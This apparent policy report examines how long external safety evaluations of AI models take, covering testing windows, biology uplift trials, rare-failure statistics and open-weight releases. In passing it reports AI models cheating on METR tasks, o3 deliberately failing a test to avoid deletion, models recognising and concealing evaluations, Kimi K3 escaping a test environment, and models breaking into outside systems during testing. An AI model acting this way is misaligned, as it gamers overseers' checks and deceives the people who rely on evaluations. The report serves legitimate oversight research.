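The European Union's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which AI companies can sign, calls at least 20 business days for testing "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, says evaluators often need at least 20 business days to assess substantially novel systems.

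Neither wording sets a fixed minimum for every model. Charnock and colleagues at one point call the Code's figure a requirement, but "appropriate for most" allows exceptions. The AEF-1 wording does not clearly cover a small update to a familiar model. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max may have been such an update, since METR judged it a low-risk incremental improvement on GPT-5.

Most of the testing windows in the table are a quarter to a half of the recommended length. UK AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, or 15% of the recommended time. METR's access to GPT-5 was the exception. It had the full 20 business days between 10 July 2025 and the launch on 7 August, although its evaluation took only three of those four weeks.

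The same dates show how late a full-length test would have finished if each tester had started on the first working day with access and used all 20 business days. This lateness does not include the time managers would need to decide what to do.

| Model and tester | First working day with access | Twentieth business day | Launch | Lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, METR | 10 July 2025 | 6 August | 7 August | −1 day |
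| Claude Sonnet 4.5, UK AISI | 22 September 2025 | 17 October | 29 September | 18 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, UK AISI | 13 November 2025 | 10 December | 24 November | 16 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo | 26 January 2026 | 20 February | 5 February | 15 days |

Anthropic could have closed these gaps by launching two or three weeks later or by giving testers a checkpoint two or three weeks sooner. The second option would not reduce sales, but the model may change before release. Charnock and colleagues note that a model can change so much in 20 business days that the evaluators' version is no longer close enough to the released one. They also list the staff time needed to oversee a longer evaluation as a drawback.

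The paper argues for longer testing windows because evaluators with one to three weeks can usually find only obvious weaknesses, using existing benchmarks and basic prompting. They lack time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. These judgements are based on a review of practice and discussions with experts. The paper does not include an experiment that gave otherwise identical teams different amounts of time.

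Charnock and colleagues list time, access to the model, and information as the three things evaluators need. Access ranges from sending the model questions and reading its answers to examining and retraining its internal parts. Information includes details of the training data and the company's own test results. In Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, attributed the better quality of METR's GPT-5 evaluation to increased access and improved methods. GPT-5 also had the longest testing window in the table, so the effect of the extra days can't be separated from that of deeper access.

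### Apollo and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and a second on Monday 26 January. Anthropic launched the model on Thursday 5 February, so Apollo had at most eight full working days to test it. Anthropic's system card, as miclchen quotes it, does not state how long Apollo had access, but Apollo has indicated that its testing time was shorter than the gap between those dates.

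Apollo concluded that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop, and it declined to give any formal assessment of the model "at this stage". Anthropic launched the model without a formal assessment from Apollo.

Apollo's reasons probably went beyond a lack of time. Four months earlier, it had found low rates of deception in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but worried that the model might be behaving well because it recognised the tests. An evaluator who suspects this needs new experiments that the model is less likely to recognise, and these take longer than rerunning existing questions. Chan told Axios that models had increasingly begun to cheat and to learn when someone was evaluating them, so other testers may face the same difficulty.

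If Apollo had published results from the tests it could finish, readers might have taken them as reassurance that it had cleared the model. Declining avoided that, but it also left Anthropic with no finding to act on, and Anthropic was not obliged to wait for one.

### Why days of access can mislead

The table includes only models with a published testing time. miclchen warns that many other models had outside tests of unknown length, so the listed times may not be typical. They could be unusually short, because testers who feel rushed have a reason to mention it, or unusually long, because companies have a reason to publish figures that look good.

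Testers may also spend their time on a version that is never released. OpenAI gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and launch candidates of o3, but describes METR's work as an evaluation of earlier checkpoints. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR reviewed failed attempts by an earlier checkpoint to see whether faults in METR's tasks had caused the failures. If the final version had failed for other reasons, that review would have missed them.

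METR had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, a version without safeguards, and the model's unedited reasoning, but still could not measure its abilities reliably. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer.

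METR's estimate depended on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. The estimate was about 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. When METR excluded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals based partly on OpenAI's own benchmark scores and the long-term trend. Extra days would have helped only if METR had used them to build tasks on which the model could not cheat.

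The time outside testers had also reveals little about a developer's own tests, which may run for months and may start on an early checkpoint, as Anthropic's slowest tests of Claude Mythos Preview did. When outsiders have little time, the public depends on the company's account of its own results. In its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used OpenAI's assurances that the company knew of no evidence contradicting METR's findings, and noted that it had not verified them.

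The evaluators' reports are not fully independent either. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's posts on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR understood that the staff were checking for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and it advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

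All these windows count back from public launch, but the danger may begin earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo, argues that external deployment is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with harmful aims could do damage during training or internal tests. Axios reported that OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during safety testing. Even METR's four weeks with GPT-5 might have begun after the decision that created this kind of risk.

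### Time to consider the results

Testers can finish before a model's release and still leave managers too little time to act on the results. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) therefore ask developers to state how long they allowed for interpreting results before deployment, and whether anyone notably disagreed about what the results meant. They developed the standard in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society.

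The standard grades what a company reports, regardless of how much time it allowed, so a developer that disclosed giving testers one afternoon would satisfy this criterion. Disclosure would still fill a gap in the record, because a testing window alone does not show whether anyone had time to use the result. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares recent reports with STREAM, argues that fuller reporting is especially useful when testing is done under significant time constraints, because it lets more reviewers look for mistakes.

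GPT-5 is one of the few models for which outsiders can estimate the time between test results and release. METR gave OpenAI preliminary results on Friday 1 August 2025, as Lucas Sato of METR confirmed in an online discussion, and OpenAI launched the model on Thursday 7 August, with three full working days in between. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR delivered preliminary findings on 14 November and published its report on the 19th, two full working days apart. Three days may be enough to read a reassuring report, but they would hardly be enough to retrain a model or build a new safeguard. If the results had been worrying, OpenAI would have had to postpone the launch or go ahead with the problem unsolved.

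Developers publish some evaluation results only after they release a model. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined how developers and outsiders report on matters such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. Of the developers' own evaluations in its data, 1,302 instances appeared with the model and 191, or 13%, came later.

OpenAI's fairness results for GPT-3.5 became available a year and a half after the model's release. Environmental figures for Google's Gemini 2.0 and Mistral's Mistral Large came out roughly six months to a year and a half after the models were released. The later reports tended to be more comprehensive, but by then users might already have chosen a model without them.

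The 13% is not an estimate of how often safety checks finish late. Reuel and colleagues left out tests for dangers such as biological weapons, including the joint evaluations by METR, Apollo and UK AISI, and they call their observations about delayed reports preliminary. They also recorded when results became public, which may be long after a company received them. For example, METR's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet is dated 4 April 2025, at least five weeks after the launch, although METR did most of the work in one week. Users could not see the findings until the report came out, but Anthropic may already have had them when it decided to release the model.

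### Whether findings changed a release

In November 2026, the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined how companies publicly responded to outside findings. It covered 1,120 findings from 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026, and classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard.

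Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the study found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. A response could be a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

The 86% is best understood as a measure of public accountability, because a company that fixed a flaw quietly, or without crediting the people who found it, would count as not having responded. The study also covers academic work and other outside reports, some of them about models that are already public. METR, for example, evaluated DeepSeek and Qwen models without the companies' involvement. The figure therefore cannot show how many warnings arrived in time to affect a launch, or how many launches companies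 postponed because of them.

OpenAI says outside assessments have shaped its deployment decisions. That may be true even if most findings have no documented response, since a company may act on the few it considers serious. In some cases there was also no reason to delay. METR did not think its results showed significant catastrophic risk from o3, and it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement. When a launch follows a reassuring result, outsiders cannot tell from it what the company would have done after a bad one.

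## How long a reliable safety test takes

METR needs at least one to two weeks to estimate a model's time horizon, although the model could finish its part of the work in about a day. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains what takes up the rest of the time.

### What fills the time

The evaluators first connect the model to a scaffold and learn how it behaves. If the model isn't public yet, they also have to set up access controls and debug an unfamiliar interface. They then try to draw out the model's full ability on a small set of practice tasks, a step called elicitation. They adjust the scaffold wherever the model fails for a trivial reason, such as being unable to open a file, because they can't tell from such a failure whether the model could have done the task.

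After that they run the main set of tasks, making six independent attempts at each, or about 1,000 in all. This should take a day, but the software often breaks or a task turns out to be faulty, and some attempts have to be restarted. The evaluators also check whether the model was allowed enough text to work with and whether it cheated. AI models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious attempts, which several reviewers then read and score. Skipping this review would be risky, since the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored the model's cheating.

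METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, 15 days after the model's launch. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 came 25 days after launch, and Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November 2025, had none until 3 February 2026. METR has limited capacity and doesn't treat every model as urgent, so some of the delay was probably time spent waiting for testing to start.

The one to two weeks also exclude preparation time, because METR already has the tasks. Its first suite, from March 2025, had 170 tasks. Ten months later, METR (2026) introduced a version with 228, including 31 that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14.

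METR also needs to know how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. METR (2026) acknowledges that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its contractors, and that counting failed attempts would make the tasks look longer.

ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that counting failed attempts raises the models' time horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every variation. A few human attempts per task may therefore be enough to follow the trend, but a developer deciding about one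 model needs that model's time horizon, which is much less certain.

Some dangers depend on what people can do with a model's help, so testers have to compare people who have the model with people who don't. In *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy report on models that recognise tests, O'Brien writes that these "uplift studies" give strong signals of real-world risk but are hard to fit in before a release.

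Safety tests can be quick when the work happens on a computer. In METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning program run faster and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. A similar trial in biology takes much longer because living cells need time to grow.

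### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help beginners do the laboratory work involved in making a virus. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The participants worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025.

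The five tasks modelled reverse genetics, the process of building a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive and growing, assemble two pieces of DNA, get cells to produce a virus, and measure RNA. The virus was a type that laboratories use widely and is not known to cause disease. Hong and colleagues told participants what to achieve but not how, let them try each task as often as they liked, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

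The AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The models' filters for dangerous requests were switched off, so the trial measured what the models could contribute without them. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

Hong and colleagues' main measure, registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

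| Outcome | AI group | Internet group | Ratio, with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24–2.62) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Grew cells, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| Success on a typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74–2.62) |

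Too few people finished the whole sequence for the trial to show whether AI models help novices complete it. The results are consistent with the models cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. After seeing how few had finished, Hong and colleagues added the analysis in the last row, which estimates a probability of about 85% that the models help with a typical task of this kind.

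The two groups differed more in how far they got. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked within the tasks, and it grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Assembling DNA went less well, because the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Heavy users of the models were no more likely to succeed at growing cells than light users.

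Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between these results and the models' high scores on written biology tests. Written tests may miss the manual skill that laboratory work requires, or beginners may not know how to get good answers from a model. Two in five people in the AI group never gave a model a picture. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations. If the second is right, the result is a poor guide to what a more practised user could do.

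A larger trial would have given a clearer answer. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with AI, a difference that about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula, a trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. Researchers would have to find laboratory space for about 700 people or run smaller groups one after another for many months.

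### Ten months after o3

Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026. By then o3 had been public for ten months, GPT-4.5 for almost twelve and Claude Opus 4 for almost nine. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, six months before publication, and participants could also use it for the last two weeks of the trial.

Stronger models had come out in the meantime. Google released Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 13 days before the paper. o4-mini, one of the models in the trial, had a time horizon of 8.4 hours on the unusual machine-learning problems in *WeirdML Time Horizons*, while Opus 4.6 had one of 37.7 hours. Those are programming problems, so the increase doesn't show how much more a novice in a laboratory would gain from the newer model. Hong and colleagues warn against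 using their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

The last laboratory session ended 128 days after o3 launched, and the paper appeared 308 days after the launch. Nobody designed the trial to inform that launch, and companies may have seen results before the public did, since an industry body that helped pay for the trial had a seat on its advisory board. But even if the trial had started on the first day of testing, it would have missed most launches. Its 39 daily sessions are almost twice the EU Code's 20 business days, and the analysis, writing and review took another six months.

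### Why better models take longer to measure

Tests that involve only a computer are also becoming slower to prepare. METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, so it needs tasks long enough for the model to fail. METR had plenty of these in early 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) put the best model's horizon at about 50 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

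In February 2026, METR (2026) described the suite it had enlarged in January as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost everything in it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, put the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A developer whose safeguards depended on whether the model could do a full 40-hour week of work could not have determined this from that result.

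The upper end is so uncertain because few tasks are that long. In March, METR (2026) had about 230 tasks covering everything from one second to more than 20 hours, and none took longer than 30 hours. With so little data, the estimates also depend on the shape of the curve, and reasonable alternatives lowered them by up to 35% for recent models. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

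Longer tasks would solve this, but they take time to prepare. If METR wants three successful human attempts at an eight-hour task, it has to pay for 24 hours of expert work. For a month-long task, or about 160 hours of full-time work, it would have to pay for 480 hours. Hiring more people doesn't shorten the month each of them needs, and some will fail or give up. Cotra says that human times for long tasks are more often guessed than measured.

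The models' attempts also get longer. METR finds that models are typically several times faster than people on tasks the models complete. At five times human speed, a model would spend 32 hours on the 160-hour task, and each restart would add up to 32 more hours.

Evaluators have to keep building longer tasks as models improve. If the best model's time horizon is 16 hours and doubles every seven months, it will pass 50 hours within a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a doubling every four months, and at that pace the horizon would reach 128 hours in a year.

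METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite. According to Newsroom America, it also adds more open-ended tasks, such as designing a new evaluation. A program can check whether code runs, but METR's researchers had to grade the designs themselves, so such tasks bring back work that automatic scoring had removed.

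Other test makers have the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes an attempt to measure what OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. The model scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 sets of problems, while the earlier GPT-5.5 did so on four. To get even a rough estimate, the evaluators added ten imaginary sets of harder problems and assumed the model would fail them all. Adding imaginary sets took no time, but it made the estimate depend partly on a guess.

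### The arithmetic of rare failures

A time horizon describes what a model can do half the time. Many safety decisions depend on something it does very rarely, such as explaining how to make a poison after refusing thousands of similar requests. Testers then need to run very many tests, even if each one is easy.

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it. The chance that *n* independent tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, testers can exclude any failure rate so high that a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest rate they can't exclude is the solution of

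(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the solution is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to a model that answers 100 million queries a day.

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate not excluded | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
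| 3 million | 1 in a million | 100 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

The last column gives upper limits, and the true number could be zero. But after 10,000 tests without a failure, a developer can't tell a model that never fails from one that fails 30,000 times a day. A single failure during testing raises the number of tests needed to rule out a failure rate of one in a million to about 4.7 million.

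Whether 3 million tests are practical depends on how long each one takes. A developer running 1,000 copies of the model at once would need a little over eight hours if each test is a single question that takes ten seconds to answer. If each test is an hour-long working session, the same 1,000 copies would need 125 days. The worst behaviour of Claude Mythos Preview appeared in long sessions, so testers can't always use short tests.

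Someone also has to judge the answers. If a test produces 3 million answers and an automatic grader wrongly flags one in 1,000, people have to read 3,000 of them, which takes 500 hours at ten minutes each.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If testers put the same question in 10,000 slightly different ways, they learn a lot about that question but very little about the other questions users will ask.

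### Forecasting failures from a small sample

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to learn more from each test by estimating the probability that a query would produce a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether it did. A model that refuses a request once may still comply one time in 500, and asking once will usually miss that.

Most queries have a tiny probability of producing harm, but a few have a much higher probability and account for much of the risk. The highest probability in a set of queries tends to rise as the set grows, and Jones and colleagues found that it rises in a fairly regular way.

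Suppose testers try 1,000 queries. The most dangerous 1% each have at least a 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) chance of producing harm, and the most dangerous 0.1% have at least a 1 in 100 (10⁻²) chance. The method assumes that each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent by the same proportion, here one third.

| Queries | Exponent | Expected chance of harm from the most dangerous query |
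|---|---|---|
| 100 | −3 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | −2 | 1% |
| 10,000 | −1.33 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.89 | 13% |

The first two rows are test results, and the last two are forecasts. Jones and colleagues fitted a line through the ten highest probabilities *p* in the sample, on a plot of −log(−log *p*) against the logarithm of the number of queries.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how dangerous the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were that close 86% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been far off. A simpler statistical method was off by a factor of about 250 on average.

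Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to believe that an unsafe model is safe. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose actions such as seeking power or avoiding being switched off. Their forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The tests were multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks the harmless answer may act differently when it has a real task and tools.

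The method saves less time than the small number of queries suggests. In most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues read the probability of one particular harmful sentence directly from the model, which is fast but misses the same instructions worded differently. In a more realistic version, they drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, or at least a million answers in all. In 75% of cases in this version, the forecasts correctly predicted when the most dangerous query would succeed more than half the time.

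The largest deployments the researchers simulated were about a thousand times the size of the test, or a few times more. Going from a test of 1,000 queries to a deployment with 100 million a day is a 100,000-fold increase. The researchers expect the method to extend that far but lacked the resources to check. They also assumed that real queries would resemble the test queries, but attackers change their approach when one fails. A forecast of trouble is therefore a good reason to delay release or add safeguards, but a reassuring forecast is weaker evidence for release.

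### What automation and early starts can save

Automation helps most with reading. When METR evaluated GPT-5, an AI model reviewed the records of GPT-5's reasoning far faster than people could have read them. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) credits this review with detecting many cases of cheating and helping to establish that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose.

Designing tests is still slow because models are not yet good at it. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. Faster computers wouldn't help much either. If a model's attempts at the test take one day of a two-week evaluation, running them instantly would still leave 13 days.

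Reusable test suites spare testers the design work until models become too capable for the suites to measure. The tests also have to stay out of the models' training data, since a model that has seen the answers will look more capable than it is. METR keeps about 85% of the tasks in its reusable suite private, which limits how much of the work other testers can share.

Starting earlier, on a checkpoint, could save the most time, especially for human trials. Following Anthropic's approach to Mythos Preview, a developer could run an eight-week trial on a checkpoint during training and use quick tests to compare it with the final model. This works only if the quick tests predict what the trial measures. Hong and colleagues found a large gap between written tests and laboratory results, so two versions with the same written score might differ in how much they help a novice.

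Switching to the newer model partway through doesn't easily solve the problem. Hong and colleagues switched to GPT-5, but their result is an average over several models, so it can't show what GPT-5 would have contributed over the full eight weeks.

### Models that recognise tests

More time doesn't help if a model behaves differently because it recognises the test. O'Brien reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research gave o3 a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers, then deliberately failed. The situation was artificial, but it shows that a low score does not always mean low ability.

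It is also becoming harder to detect when a model recognises a test. In UK AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A model can recognise a test and still behave as it normally would, so these figures don't show how often the test results were misleading.

Safety testing could take much longer if a model can recognise tests. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it would with real users. If it recognises 80% of tests, only one in five is informative. Three million clean tests would then exclude a failure rate of five in a million instead of one in a million, and testers would need 15 million to exclude the lower rate. They would need 300 million if the model recognised 99% of tests, and no number would be enough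 if it recognised all of them.

Improving the tests would help more than adding new ones. O'Brien recommends giving outside evaluators access to a model's internal workings, because some techniques that rely on this access can suppress the model's awareness of being tested. O'Brien also recommends keeping the model's written reasoning readable, so that people can see when it treats a task as a possible test. Both measures would require developers to give evaluators more access than they usually get, and evaluators would need time to use it.

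A model's ability to recognize tests also makes testing harder to automate. O'Brien notes that Anthropic and OpenAI used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to help debug the software that tested those same models. This speeds up the work, but a model with harmful aims could sabotage the tests. To guard against that, people or a separate system would have to check the model's changes, which would use up some of the time saved.

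## Tests made before model weights are published

A late test result is least useful once a developer has published a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies or force users to install a fix. Anyone who holds the weights can also train the model further until it stops refusing requests, so the developer can't rely on the model's built-in safeguards. CAISI notes in its report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, no matter how well those safeguards resist jailbreaks.

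A model's large size offers a little protection against misuse. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, so nobody will run it on a laptop. A criminal group or a government could still rent the computers needed to run it.

Tests that inform a decision to publish a model's weights have to cover what the model could do after someone alters it, as well as what it does at release.

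### OpenAI's simulated attacker

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who has technical skill, good training infrastructure, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. The researchers played this role using OpenAI's best training techniques and concentrated on biology and hacking.

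The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions OpenAI wanted to answer. One was whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The other was whether publishing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

After retraining, the model refused almost no dangerous requests and kept its general abilities. Wallace and colleagues then compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model below the High threshold, and with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three competing open-weight models.

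| Tests | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology tests | One point better on one test, worse on the others | Generally the strongest, often by little |
| SecureBio's four biology tests | About equal on average | 3–5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Hacking contests | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated computer networks | Neither completed any without hints | Not compared |

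Extra training on hacking made little difference, because most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per problem to solve 75% of the professional-level contest problems. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach High capability in either field.

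In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release of the company's open-weight model from that month to later in the summer, citing an unexpected research result. On 11 July, about a week before the new date, he postponed it again to allow more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August, about three weeks after the date it had missed.

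The study seems to have been done partly before that second delay and partly during it. SecureBio had finished its tests before Kimi K2 came out on 11 July, but Qwen3 Thinking did not come out until 25 July, so OpenAI must have tested it in the last eleven days before release. OpenAI therefore had the Qwen3 Thinking results by release only because it waited.

Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had. But the researchers had limited training data and simple tools, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. Attackers can also return to the same weights years later with training methods that nobody had in 2025.

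The comparison with o3 is also only as reassuring as the evidence about o3. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, in which novices could use o3, was still running when OpenAI published gpt-oss. Its results came out six months later and were consistent with a wide range of effects.

### Filtering what a model learns

If anyone can train away a model's refusals, its developer might do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. OpenAI filtered hazardous text from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several of the biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues saw little effect from the halving. On biology tests, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini, which was trained without that cut.

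In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered training data more systematically. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, removing text related to biological threats from the training data of some. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models substantially resisted this training, outperforming safeguards added after training by more than a factor of ten. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

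The protection is incomplete because the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or found by a search tool. The models were tiny by current standards, since Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters. A much larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology, but the experiment did not test this.

Filtering also moves the important decision earlier, because a developer has to choose what data to leave out before the main training begins, often months before anyone can test the finished model. If a test a week before publication shows that the model can provide too much information about pathogens, the developer can't fix this by filtering without repeating much of the training. It can still withhold the weights, or publish them and accept the risk.

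### Twelve days with Kimi K3.1 Pro

When Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to users on 23 October 2026, it promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to publish the weights by 4 November. It published them on that date. Anyone who found a problem in between would have had to persuade the company to break a public promise.

Moonshot had already completed its own most important check. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed the model's hacking ability rising during training and traced it to security material in the training data and training tasks. It removed this material from two stages of training, kept the general coding tasks, and compared the result with a version trained without the cuts. Both versions had three attempts at each test task, which was to write a working attack on a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel. *Moonshot releases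 Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives scores for two other models on the same test.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open-weight rival | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts lowered the model's score by 9.5 percentage points, only about a sixth of its gain over Kimi K3. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison, since few developers show what a safeguard achieved. But 81% is a high score for a model that anyone can download, and the comparison doesn't measure how much further training would restore the lost points.

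Outsiders had at most eight working days with the service before the weights came out. A team that started on the first day and took the 20 business days that the EU's Code recommends would have finished on 19 November, 15 days after the weights came out. Eight days would have been enough for automated tests and perhaps a time-horizon estimate, but not for a laboratory trial with novices.

Moonshot's previous release gives a better idea of what testers can learn in a short window. The company opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before that deadline. The institutes found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. K3 achieved the most serious kind of break-in on none of the 41 tasks involving the software inside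 the Chrome browser, while the strongest models did so on 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

The institutes learned a useful amount in a week, and the findings were mildly reassuring. But they could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and their overall estimate of K3's hacking ability was based on one benchmark. According to Constantin, K3 drew scrutiny in August, after the weights were due to be published, for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

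Access through a service also rules out the kind of test that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, because outsiders can send the model questions but can't retrain it as an attacker could. Twelve days of questions would show how K3.1 Pro behaves as Moonshot built it, but would show much less about how it could behave after retraining.

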